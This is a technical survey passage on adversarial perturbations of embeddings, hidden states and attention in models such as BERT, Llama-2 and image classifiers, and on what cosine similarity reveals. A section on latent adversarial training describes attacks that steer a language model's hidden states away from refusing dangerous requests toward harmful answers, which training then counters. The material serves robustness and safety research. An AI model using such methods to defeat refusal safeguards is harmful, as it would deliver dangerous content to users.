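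Besides lowering similarity, Ramanaik and colleagues also steer hidden states, but towards the directions that the next weight matrix shrinks most rather than towards another image. Less of the signal then gets through. On 100 images, descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL, one of three models they tested, scored between 8% and 20% lower on similarity in meaning to the original descriptions than they did under the best competing attack. On Gemma 3 the difference was at most 0.8%.

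### Adding δ at a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the model in two. The first part, f, maps the input to the hidden states of a chosen layer, and the second, g, maps those hidden states to the output. In this notation, adversarial training on embeddings looks for the δ that maximizes L( g(f(x + δ)), y ). Casper and colleagues move δ outside f:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

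PGD solves the inner problem, as before. Since f(x) does not change during the attack, the model computes it only once, and each step on δ runs forward and backward through g alone. The weight update still trains both f and g.

The choice of layer determines how much of the network lies between the perturbation and the answer. If f is only the embedding lookup, LAT is the same as adversarial training on embeddings. At the other extreme, f is the whole encoder and g is a linear head. With two labels and weight rows w₁ for the correct one and w₂ for the other, the head's answer depends only on (w₁ − w₂) · C, where C is the classification token's final vector. The worst δ is then

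δ = −ε · (w₁ − w₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

for every sentence with that label. If w₁ − w₂ has length 1, a δ of length 2.54 is enough to lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.60. This attack demands a wider margin from each sentence but reveals nothing about how the encoder processes it.

Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and comparing the models' performance on clean and attacked data. For transformers they settled on a fairly early layer, such as layer 3 in a 24-layer text classifier. The choice of layer is a setting that LAT has and training on perturbed embeddings lacks. Tuning it for robustness requires some attacks to test against, even though LAT aims to protect against failures nobody has foreseen.

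### Limits on a hidden-layer perturbation

A norm bound applies the same scale to every entry of δ. That is reasonable for pixels, which all vary over a similar range, but the entries of a hidden state vary over different ranges. If one entry usually varies by about 0.1 and another by about 10, a change of 1 is very large for the first and small for the second. One remedy is to measure each entry's change relative to its usual spread. Casper and colleagues tested a normalized distance alongside the ordinary norm and found no clear difference in the results.

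They also clip the perturbed activations to the range of the clean ones, to keep the attack out of parts of the space unrelated to the model's normal operation. They describe this range as running from the lowest to the highest activation of any neuron in the batch, so the whole layer shares a single range. If the clean activations run from −6 to 9, an entry that normally stays within 0.2 of zero can still go to 9, so clipping removes extreme values but does not solve the problem of scale.

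Clipping also does not make the perturbed states reachable from real text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 there are about 2 × 10³¹ possible sequences of seven tokens, so their hidden states form a finite set of isolated points in a continuous space of 5,376 dimensions. Even if the input can be any embedding, not just those of words, the reachable states do not fill this space. Each of BERT's layers ends with a normalization that fixes the mean and spread of every token's vector before a learned rescaling. Adding an arbitrary δ breaks this pattern, so no choice of embeddings can produce the result.

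Perturbing the embeddings x by δ moves the hidden states by f(x + δ) − f(x), and a hidden-layer attack could add that displacement directly if its bound were large enough. With such a bound, a hidden-layer attack can do everything an embedding attack can and more. An attack with an ε of 0.1 at the embeddings is therefore not equal in strength to one with an ε of 0.1 at layer 3.

### Pushing towards a chosen output

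In a classifier with two labels, an attack that makes the correct label less likely makes the other more likely. A generative model can give many different wrong responses. When it should refuse a dangerous request, for example, an attack can make the refusal less likely by making the model produce nonsense, and training against such attacks may do little to prevent a harmful answer.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore give the attack a target. Each training example has a prompt x, a desirable response y and an undesirable one ỹ. In its basic form the attack solves

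min over allowed δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

This makes the undesirable response as likely as possible. For refusals, Sheshadri and colleagues use a loss with two parts. A "toward" term is low when a given response is likely, and an "away" term is low when a given response is unlikely. The attack and the training use the same loss with the responses exchanged:

- Attack: choose δ to minimize toward(ỹ) + away(y).
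- Training: choose the weights to minimize toward(y) + away(ỹ), with δ in place.

The attack thus pushes the model towards the harmful answer and away from the refusal, and training teaches it to refuse all the same.

The perturbation covers only the prompt's tokens because the two sides work with different responses. A vector fitted to the third word of the harmful answer would have no counterpart in the refusal. The perturbation applies to the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Perturbing several layers generally worked better than perturbing one, and Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four, spread through the network. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. PGD optimizes the four perturbations together, but each has its own bound.

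Training only on harmful requests could damage the model's behaviour on ordinary ones. To limit this, researchers either alternate this training with fine-tuning on harmless conversations or penalize the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on such conversations.

### Perturbing attention

Attacking attention involves perturbing far fewer numbers than attacking a full layer of hidden states. The recurrent network that Kitada and Iyatomi used gives each word a single attention score, so the perturbation for "a smile on your face" has five numbers. The attack uses the one-step formula, with g now the gradient of the task loss with respect to the scores.

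Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so the entries of g sum to zero and the attack can only shift attention from some words to others. For example, three words with scores (2, 1, 0) have weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the first score by 0.71 and raising the second by the same amount is a perturbation of length 1, and it changes the weights to 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10, so the second word now has the largest weight.

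Kitada and Iyatomi also propose a variant that builds the perturbation from differences between attention scores. For each word, it lists the differences between that word's score and the others, scales the list to unit length, and searches for the combination of differences that raises the loss most. For scores (1.0, 1.1, 0.9), the first word's list is (0, −0.1, 0.1), which becomes (0, −0.71, 0.71) after scaling. Scores of (1, 2, 0) give the same result. The scaling therefore magnifies differences in sentences where attention is nearly even, and Kitada and Iyatomi argue that training with it makes the model distinguish important words more clearly. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* extends the variant to unlabelled text.

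Adversarial Self-Attention (ASA), which Wu and colleagues built for transformers, applies its mask by adding a matrix μ inside the softmax:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + μ) · V

Each entry of μ is either 0, which changes nothing, or −∞, which reduces the weight for that pair of tokens to zero. The blocked weight goes to the remaining tokens. In the example with scores (2, 1, 0), blocking the first word raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

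An attack cannot take small gradient steps on a matrix whose entries are either on or off. Instead, ASA adds a small trained module to every layer. The module receives the layer's incoming hidden states, computes a second set of queries and keys from them, and turns their products into a mask. Its parameters, η, stay in place from batch to batch, whereas PGD computes a new δ each time. The module learns to maximize

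KL( clean prediction ‖ masked prediction ) − τ · (number of blocked pairs)

(The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but its text makes clear that the penalty should discourage blocking.) The model, meanwhile, learns to minimize the task loss plus the same divergence. Reversing the sign of the gradient before it reaches the module lets one backward pass train both the model and the module. Training this way takes about twice as long as ordinary training on texts of 512 tokens. Early masks are arbitrary because η starts at random, but Wu and colleagues expect them to do little harm because learning rates are very low at that stage.

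ASA can block token pairs in any layer, so its masks show where blocking has the most effect relative to its penalty. The share of blocked pairs falls almost steadily from the bottom layer to the top. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the tokens' vectors becoming more alike in higher layers, so that it matters less which tokens attend to each other. Casper and colleagues also settled on an early layer, using a different method and a different kind of perturbation.

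### Random noise at every layer

The simplest way to perturb hidden states is to skip the attack. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *HyPe*, add random noise to the input of every transformer layer during fine-tuning. If gᵢ is the i-th layer and hᵢ its input, then

hᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ( hᵢ + nᵢ )

Each entry of the noise nᵢ comes either from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ or from a uniform distribution between −σ and σ. The noise that enters the first layer passes through all the later layers, and each of them adds its own noise. Training uses only the perturbed loss, and the finished model runs without noise.

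HyPe needs one forward and one backward pass, like ordinary fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues compared it with R3F, a method by Aghajanyan and colleagues that adds noise to the embeddings and penalizes the resulting change in the prediction. At the same batch size, R3F used 16 gigabytes of memory and HyPe used about 11.

HyPe involves no optimization, so it is a natural counterpart to LAT, but it is not a matched control. HyPe perturbs every layer, while Casper and colleagues perturb only one, and Yuan and colleagues switch off dropout on the hidden states because HyPe works better without it. Any of these choices could explain a difference in results between the two methods. Casper and colleagues ran a closer comparison by training models with random hidden-layer perturbations of the same norm as the adversarial ones.

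## What a changed prediction implies about the representation

Wu and colleagues say that standard attacks have a minor effect on the encoder, but an attack that changes the prediction must have some effect. The head's only input is the contextualized representation h, so if h(x + δ) = h(x), it computes the same probabilities for both inputs. A changed prediction therefore proves that h changed, but doesn't show by how much or in which directions.

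### The smallest move that changes an answer

For a linear head there is a minimum distance. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that the answer y cannot change unless h moves by at least

min over other labels j of |z_y − z_j| / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The vector w_j is the head's weight vector for label j, and z_j = w_j · h is that label's score before the softmax. If there are two labels and one has a probability of 0.95, their scores differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If w₁ − w₂ has length 1, h must move by at least 2.94 to change the predicted label.

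Whether a distance of 2.94 is large depends on the length of h. BERT's last normalization gives each token's vector a length of about √768, or 27.7, before the learned rescaling. Two vectors of this length separated by 2.94 have a cosine similarity of 0.994. A perturbation can therefore flip a confident answer while keeping the similarity very close to 1, provided it moves h entirely in the direction that affects the answer.

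A representation can also move much further than the minimum without changing the answer. Nern and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen image encoders, including one trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With that encoder, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs kept their correct label under attack. But the representation stayed within the minimum distance for only 13.4% when an attack tried to move it as far as possible. So for at least 28.8% of the photographs, an attack could push the representation past the minimum, but the attack on the label failed.

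### What the gradient carries back to the encoder

By the chain rule, the gradient of the task loss with respect to the embeddings is

g = Jᵀ Wᵀ (p − e)

where p holds the predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct label and zeros elsewhere. W is the head's weight matrix. J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each entry of h changes with each entry of the embeddings. The difference p − e measures the error, Wᵀ converts it into a direction in representation space, and Jᵀ converts that direction into a change to the embeddings.

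With two labels, of which label 1 is correct, the part that comes from the head is

Wᵀ(p − e) = −(1 − p₁)(w₁ − w₂)

With two labels, the sentence affects the gradient at the head's input only through the factor 1 − p₁, which is 0.05 when p₁ is 0.95. A perturbation added just before the head would therefore follow a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. With k labels there are at most k − 1 independent directions. Because BERT's head reads only the classification token, the gradient is zero at the final vectors of the other six tokens in "a smile on your face". Perturbing those tokens can affect the prediction only in earlier layers, where the classification token can still attend to them.

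This restriction also applies when the virtual objective replaces the task loss. For two labels and a linear head, the Hessian at δ = 0 is p₁p₂ · qqᵀ, where q = Jᵀ(w₁ − w₂). Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is q, which is parallel to the gradient of the task loss. The similarity term in CreAT avoids the restriction because its gradient enters the encoder at h without passing through W.

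The restriction applies only to the changes that the attack targets, however, and the attack can change other parts of the representation too. To first order, a perturbation δ moves the representation by Jδ. Suppose h has two entries and the head uses only the second. A change of (a, b) to the embeddings changes the first entry by 4a + 3b and the second by b. An output-driven attack designed to raise the second entry uses δ = (0, ε), which raises it by ε but also raises the unused first entry by 3ε. If the first entry had depended on a alone, the same attack would not have changed it. The gradient is identical in both cases. Whether an output-driven attack disturbs the rest of the representation therefore depends on the encoder and can only be determined by measurement.

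### A two-dimensional case

Take h = (10, 0.5) and a head that answers "positive" whenever the second entry is above zero.

| New representation | Distance moved | Cosine similarity to h | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −0.5) | 1 | 0.995 | Changes to "negative" |
| (−10, 0.5) | 20 | −0.995 | Stays "positive" |

Moving the vector to (10, −0.5) flips the prediction to "negative" but turns the vector by less than 6 degrees. Moving it to (−10, 0.5) almost reverses its direction without affecting the output. An attacker trying to change the output would look for a move like the first, while one trying only to lower similarity could use the second. The similarity between the original and perturbed vectors is therefore not evidence of whether the prediction has changed.

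Hidden states in real models can be similarly lopsided. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. In BERT's eleventh layer, one dimension out of 768 contributed 88%. They then set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, another transformer language model, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity in the last layer barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT's last layer. The study compared different tokens rather than clean and perturbed versions of one token, but cosine similarity is calculated the same way in both cases. If a dominant dimension stays the same, the similarity can remain high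 even when the other dimensions change considerably.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced the other kind of change in image classifiers, one that leaves the prediction the same. They built an invertible network, whose output determines its input exactly, and classified images using only as many entries of that output as there are classes. They then combined those entries from one image with the remaining entries from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network had an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as a standard one. The result shows that a good classifier can ignore most of a representation, but the changes were far larger than any norm bound would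 allow, so it doesn't show that a small perturbation can exploit this.

Changing a hidden state along a direction that the output weights map to zero can still affect the prediction if a normalization step follows the change. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that some last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B write mostly into directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, yet change the model's confidence through normalization. For example, if a network rescales (10, 0.5) to a fixed length, doubling the first entry before rescaling roughly halves the second entry of the result. BERT's classification head receives vectors that have already gone through the last normalization, so only changes made before that step can have this effect.

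### New heads and discarded heads

At the start of fine-tuning, the head's weights are random, and so is the direction w₁ − w₂. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that eventually separates the labels, and the cosine between them is typically about 0.03 in magnitude. An output-driven attack at this stage therefore probes the encoder along a more or less arbitrary direction, which changes as the head is trained.

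In ordinary training, the gradient also has to pass through the head to reach the representation. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, write the change in a representation after one update as a product of three factors: a term for the encoder, the head's gradient and the error e − p. For a linear head, the head's gradient is its weights. When they fine-tuned a network with an untrained head, the head's gradient changed sharply at the beginning, which can push the representation in inconsistent directions.

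They also tested how closely encoders and heads depend on each other. In seven runs, they started with a small network pre-trained on handwritten digits, trained only the head for a different length of time, and then fine-tuned the whole network. Pairing each of the seven encoders with each of the seven heads gave 49 models. Encoders from runs with little or no initial head training worked poorly with heads from other runs, while the rest could exchange heads with almost no loss. A direction that strongly affects one fine-tuned model's predictions may therefore have little effect on another's, even when both solve the same task.

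Discarding the head after training raises a similar problem. If adversarial training trains the toy encoder to keep its second entry safely above zero, it offers no protection to a later task whose head reads the first entry. Wu and colleagues argue that CreAT suits pre-training for this reason, since only the encoder is kept. But the word-guessing head used in pre-training has about 30,000 weight vectors, one for each vocabulary entry, which can easily span all 768 dimensions. An output-driven attack in pre-training can therefore reach any direction, though each hidden word supplies only one direction at a time. The argument that such attacks miss directions the head doesn't read is strongest for classifiers with few labels and considerably weaker for pre-training.

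An encoder that hardly moves under any allowed perturbation does offer protection to later heads. Nern and colleagues prove that, for any linear head trained with the usual classification loss,

average rise in loss ≤ 2 · (length of the longest weight vector) · (average largest displacement of h)

For the CIFAR-100 encoder with a CIFAR-10 head, the longest weight vector had length 4.4 and the average displacement was 0.98, so the bound on the increase in loss was 8.6. The actual increase was 0.74. The bound is loose, but it applies even to heads that nobody has trained yet.

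It also requires the encoder to stay frozen, but BERT users normally fine-tune the whole model. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9% for the encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-100 but rose from 15.8% to 38.4% for one pre-trained on ImageNet. The encoder's sensitivity before fine-tuning did not predict accuracy under attack afterward.

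### What a 1-Lipschitz head guarantees

Another approach is to constrain the head. A function g is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs never lie further apart than its inputs:

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖

Aghajanyan and colleagues use this constraint in R4F, an extension of their noise-based method R3F. They divide each of the head's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They reason that, with the head constrained, a penalty on changes in the output also limits changes in the representation.

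The constraint sets a minimum on how far the representation must move. If the scores change by 2, h has moved by at least 2. With two labels, the length of w₁ − w₂ is at most √2, so overturning a probability of 0.95 requires h to move by at least 2.94/√2, or about 2.08. Without the constraint, a head with very large weights could turn a tiny movement into a confident wrong answer. Even with it, two vectors of length 27.7 can be 2.08 apart and still have a cosine similarity of 0.997.

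The constraint doesn't set a maximum on how far the hidden state can move for a given change in output. The toy head multiplies the first entry of h by 0 and the second by 1, which makes it 1-Lipschitz, but its output is unchanged when h moves 20 units to (−10, 0.5). A maximum would require the smallest singular value, the least factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, to be above zero. It is zero for a head with two labels and 768 inputs, because such a head maps at least 766 independent directions to zero.

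In an appendix, Aghajanyan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distributions of representations before and after a weight update. The bound does not address attacks on the input. The derivation also relies on the determinant of W, and only square matrices have determinants, so it does not cover an ordinary classification head. More generally, passing two distributions through the same function never increases the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between outputs gives only a lower bound on the divergence between representations. The two divergences are equal when the function is invertible.

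Even if the head's output depends on every direction, the representation can move a long way with little effect on the prediction, because the softmax saturates. For example, if the gap between two scores grows from 10 to 20, the KL divergence between the two predictions is only about 0.0004. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use saturation to construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, even though no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. Such a map must exist if the predictions match exactly and both the weight vectors and the representations span the whole space.

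### Two networks with the same answers

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently. One computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation and w is its linear head. The other uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the head Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the outputs are equal, and any perturbation of the input changes both by the same amount.

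A vector added to the representation behaves differently. In the original network, δ changes the output by w · δ. In the other it changes the output by w · Qδ. The most harmful δ of length ε for the original network points along w, and if Q is a rotation or reflection, the share of the harm that carries over is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is random, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. Its mean is 0 and its variance 1/H, and its typical size for large H is

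average of |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

For H = 768 this is about 0.029, so the vector typically has about 3% of its original effect, and half the time the effect has the wrong sign. The chance that |R| reaches 0.2 is below one in two million.

Swapping the two entries of the toy representation illustrates the result. The new network represents the same input as (0.5, 10), and its head uses only the first entry. Adding (0, −1) flips the original network's answer but not the new network's, because there it only lowers the second entry from 10 to 9.

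Rotations and reflections preserve cosine similarity, but other choices of Q do not. Dividing the unread entry of the original toy network by 20 changes h to (0.5, 0.5), and the input attack that used to produce (10, −0.5) now produces (0.5, −0.5). The network's predictions stay the same on both clean and attacked inputs, but the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked states drops from 0.995 to 0. The same kind of rescaling is possible in BERT, because its last normalization multiplies each entry by a learned scale and a linear head can compensate for any nonzero change to that scale. A model's predictions therefore do not determine the cosine similarity.

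To test the difference in transfer, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers with different random seeds. Each reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them to another chosen class. They ran the search on one, three, five or seven of the networks and added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the hidden states at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

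Pixel perturbations were about as effective on networks outside the search as on those used in it, or slightly less effective. Hidden-layer perturbations succeeded against the networks used in the search but rarely against others. The occasional exceptions were at layer 1, where the representations may not yet have diverged as much. Neither a larger bound nor more networks in the search improved transfer. The evidence is limited to one pair of classes and to bounds from 0.25 to 1.0 per entry. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest bound allows each value to change by a quarter of the full range, which is enough to draw visible features of the target class that any good classifier might recognize.

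In language models, learned vectors placed before the text also mostly failed to transfer between independently trained models, but they did transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

The exception fits the theorem because fine-tuned versions of one model start with the same representation and Q stays close to the identity. The hidden states of these versions had average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Two BERT classifiers fine-tuned from the same weights may therefore share more weaknesses than the figure of 0.029 suggests. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. Their formula also assumes that δ enters just before a linear head, but in the ResNet experiment, several nonlinear layers followed it.

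## Measurements of hidden states under attack

Wu and colleagues claim that standard attacks mainly fool the head. They base this on measurements they made while fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT on SST-2, MNLI, DREAM and HellaSwag.

### Loss and similarity on four tasks

They trained BERT on each task with three kinds of perturbation: random vectors, an ordinary attack on the task loss, and CreAT. During training they recorded the loss and the cosine similarity between each token's final vector with and without the perturbation, keeping only the lowest similarity in each text. They averaged both measurements over the first 20% of training steps because the model becomes harder to disturb as adversarial training continues.

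The ordinary attack produced the highest loss on all four tasks, but it lowered the similarity of the representations much more than random noise did only on SST-2 and MNLI. The difference was slight on DREAM, and there was none on HellaSwag. CreAT produced the lowest similarity on every task.

CreAT's task loss was lower than the ordinary attack's on every task. This counts against Wu and colleagues' argument that the similarity term makes a good δ easier to find, if a good δ is one that raises the task loss. Moving the encoder seems to produce a lower task loss, but how much lower is unclear because the published plot shifts the losses along the axis for readability.

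The HellaSwag result is odd because even an attack through an untrained head should usually move the representation more than random noise does. The attack's gradient is backpropagated through the encoder, so it favours directions in the embeddings to which the encoder is sensitive. Suppose an encoder stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. A random perturbation of length 0.1 typically moves the output by about 0.22. An attack of the same length that tries to raise the sum of the two outputs points mostly in the first direction and moves the output by about 0.29.

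Dropout might have hidden the difference between random noise and the attack. If it switched off different units in the clean and perturbed passes, it could have caused most of the change in the representation in both cases.

Text length could also matter, since the bound of 0.1 applies to the whole text. If the perturbation is spread evenly, each token's share has length 0.038 in a seven-token phrase, but only 0.009 in a text of 128 tokens, the limit for DREAM and HellaSwag. A dialogue is usually much longer than a sentence from a film review. The tasks on which the attack barely moved the encoder may be the ones with longer texts.

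The methods are also hard to compare because each one trained its own copy of BERT. A lower similarity under CreAT could reflect a stronger attack or a model that CreAT had already changed. Averaging over early steps reduces this problem, but the head has learned least in those steps. On HellaSwag, training made three passes through the data, so the first 20% of training ended before the first pass did. Applying all three perturbations to the same finished model would be a cleaner test.

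### Where the two attacks diverge

Wu and colleagues also measured the similarity between clean and perturbed hidden states at each of BERT's twelve layers, under both CreAT and the ordinary attack. The similarity was about the same for both attacks in the lower layers, but CreAT reduced it more in layers 10 to 12.

Some of that gap is by design, since CreAT chooses δ for its effect on the output of layer 12. The agreement in the lower layers is more informative, because it suggests that CreAT finds a direction that the last few layers amplify, or at least don't damp, rather than perturbing the hidden states more strongly throughout the network.

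CreAT also disturbed attention more, as measured by the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed attention weights. For scale, changing three attention weights from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.36, 0.54, 0.10) gives a divergence of about 0.21. Neither attack targets attention directly, so this difference does not follow from the objective in the same way. The task used for these comparisons is missing from both the caption and the discussion, which matters because the ordinary attack already moved the encoder considerably on SST-2 and MNLI.

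### How disturbances travel through BERT

In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) studied how random noise affects hidden states in the 24-layer version of BERT on MRPC, a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. They added noise to the output of one layer, with a norm equal to 5% of that output's norm, and measured the distance between the clean and noisy hidden states at each later layer. The distance shrank rapidly in the lower layers but became volatile in the higher ones. More accurate models usually had smaller distances near the top.

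This fits the layer-by-layer results for CreAT, in that the top layers handle disturbances least predictably. But damping random noise is no guarantee of damping an attack. For small noise, the leading term that Hua and colleagues derive is

average squared displacement ≈ σ² · ‖J‖²

where σ is the standard deviation of each noise entry and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. This averages over all directions, while an attack looks for the most sensitive one. Suppose a layer stretches one of 768 directions by 10 and halves all the others. Random noise of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.06, but an attack along the sensitive direction grows to 1.

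Small changes to real text behave differently from random noise. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) used a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews and replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. In each of 500 texts, they chose the five tokens whose replacement changed the embeddings least, mostly punctuation marks and numbers. The average distance between clean and altered hidden states grew with depth until the last layer, where it fell. The variance of this distance also grew with depth.

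These results may differ from those of Hua and colleagues because the difference between two real tokens lies along directions the encoder has learned to use, whereas most random directions carry little information. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall at the end to fine-tuning, which makes the last layer behave more like a classifier. Each layer's learned rescaling, which stretches or shrinks distances, could also explain part of the fall.

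Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *IM-BERT*, approached the problem through the theory of differential equations. They treat each layer as one step in a numerical solution. An ordinary residual connection adds a function of the old hidden state:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γ · φ(hₜ₋₁)

In the simplified model, φ multiplies a disturbance by a negative number λ, so each step multiplies the disturbance by 1 + γλ. With γ = 1 and λ = −3, that factor is −2, and the disturbance grows 4,096-fold over twelve layers. An implicit step applies φ to the new state hₜ instead of the previous state, which changes the factor to 1/(1 − γλ). In this example the factor is one quarter, so the disturbance shrinks toward zero.

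This guarantee depends on λ being negative. If λ is 0.5, the ordinary step multiplies a disturbance by 1.5 and the implicit step multiplies it by 2, so the implicit step is worse. Kim and colleagues did not measure BERT's hidden states to check whether λ is negative. To test where in the network implicit connections help, they added them to different groups of layers, fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data and tested on the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE, averaging the results over three runs.

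| Layers with implicit connections | Accuracy on altered text |
|---|---|
| None | 29.1% |
| 1–3 | 37.8% |
| 4–6 | 41.2% |
| 7–9 | 35.8% |
| 10–12 | 29.3% |
| All | 39.2% |

Each group of three layers required the same extra computation, so computation alone can't explain the differences between groups. Stabilizing layers 10 to 12 barely helped, although CreAT and the ordinary attack diverge in those layers. A disturbance that becomes visible near the top layers may have to be stopped much earlier in the network.

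### Image classifiers as a contrast

Output-driven attacks on images can move hidden states far. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) attacked five convolutional networks, trying to make them classify each image as a chosen other class. They used 50 images from each of eight classes and compared clean and attacked hidden states at four depths. The cosine similarity between the two fell with depth, and fell faster in the deeper layers. Under PGD and a closely related attack, it dropped to nearly 0.2 in the final layers of two networks, ResNet50 and MobileNet.

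None of these attacks targeted the representation, so they show that output-driven attacks can still affect the encoder. This doesn't contradict the HellaSwag result, however. The attacks on BERT took only one or two steps, within a bound chosen to improve training, so the contrast may be due as much to attack strength as to the type of network.

Mikriukov and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It typically lowered similarity less than PGD did, so PGD apparently caused more movement than was needed to change the label.

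The attacks moved hidden states mostly along relatively few directions. Depending on the network and the attack, between 0.3% and 11.5% of the principal components (the directions along which the displacements vary most) accounted for half the variance. Pushing a clean hidden state along one prominent direction could raise the network's confidence in the target class, though more slowly than the full displacement did. Attacks aimed at the same class tended to share directions, even when they used different methods or started from different classes. This is roughly what one would expect if the gradient enters the network through a few rows of head weights.

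### When the text itself changes

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied corrupted text in four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, all of which read from left to right. They used six kinds of corruption, including typing errors, random tokens, synonyms and shuffled word order. To compare hidden states in GPT-2 they used centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / ( ‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖ )

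The rows of A are the clean token vectors and the rows of B are the perturbed ones, with the average of each column subtracted. CKA compares how the vectors within each matrix are arranged relative to one another. If a perturbation rotated every vector by 90 degrees in the same way, each token's cosine similarity with its clean version would drop to 0, but CKA would stay at 1.

Chan and colleagues found that different measures ranked the effects of perturbing GPT-2's input differently, whether they measured the output or the hidden states. Replacing 30% of the tokens or 30% of the words at random changed the generated text by almost the same amount, 0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the loss rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with random tokens and only to 7.4 with random words. In the hidden states, typing errors and random characters lowered centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity,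 the most, while shuffling left it comparatively high.

Part of the measured effect of typing errors comes from tokenization. A misspelled word may split into more tokens, which shifts the later tokens, so a position-by-position comparison of hidden states matches the wrong ones. Vector perturbations avoid this problem because they leave the tokens in place.

Chan and colleagues also ran the HotFlip attack on GPT-2. At each randomly chosen position, HotFlip uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tries them, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The control put random tokens in the same positions. This is the nearest equivalent in real text to the comparison of ordinary attacks with random noise on BERT, and here the attack disrupted both the output and the hidden states more than the control did. However, the control did not match the distance between old and new embeddings,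 so some of HotFlip's advantage may have come from choosing more distant tokens.

If a word substitution changes a text's meaning, an encoder should represent the text differently. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to judge the replacements made by four attacks on BERT. For the best-rated attack, TextFooler, only 24% of replacements seen in context scored above 5 on a seven-point scale of agreement that the meaning was unchanged. Most attacks replace several words, and if each replacement has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that two are both acceptable is about 6%. Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

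### What cosine similarity can miss

A high similarity between clean and perturbed vectors means little if unrelated vectors are also similar. Conti and colleagues took one film review and looked up the vocabulary embedding closest to each final hidden state. For many different words it was the same one, "scenery". The word "ashamed" remained the closest match to its own hidden state up to layer 9, but by layer 11 it had dropped out of the top five. One review isn't enough to establish how common this is, but the result fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that a single dimension dominates similarity between random tokens in BERT's eleventh layer.

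Cosine similarity is hard to interpret when vectors share a large component. Suppose the vector for "smile" is (10, 3, 0) and the one for "face" is (10, 0, 3). Their similarity is 0.92, so a perturbation that turned one into the other would appear mild. Subtracting the shared 10 first would reduce the similarity to 0. Wu and colleagues compare their attacks with random noise, which helps to rank the attacks, but a comparison with unrelated tokens would show whether any displacement was large.

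Because they use the lowest token in each text, their results may also depend on text length. If one token in a hundred is unusually fragile, a text of 20 tokens has an 18% chance of containing one, compared with 72% for a text of 128. In a long text, fragile tokens could set the minimum under both random noise and the attack, hiding a difference at the classification token, the only one BERT's standard head uses. The minimum could also fall because of a token that has no effect on the answer.

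Cosine similarity ignores vector length. This is less of a problem at BERT's output, because the last normalization makes the vectors almost equally long before the learned rescaling. Cosine similarity could miss a large change in the length of a hidden state that has not been normalized this way.

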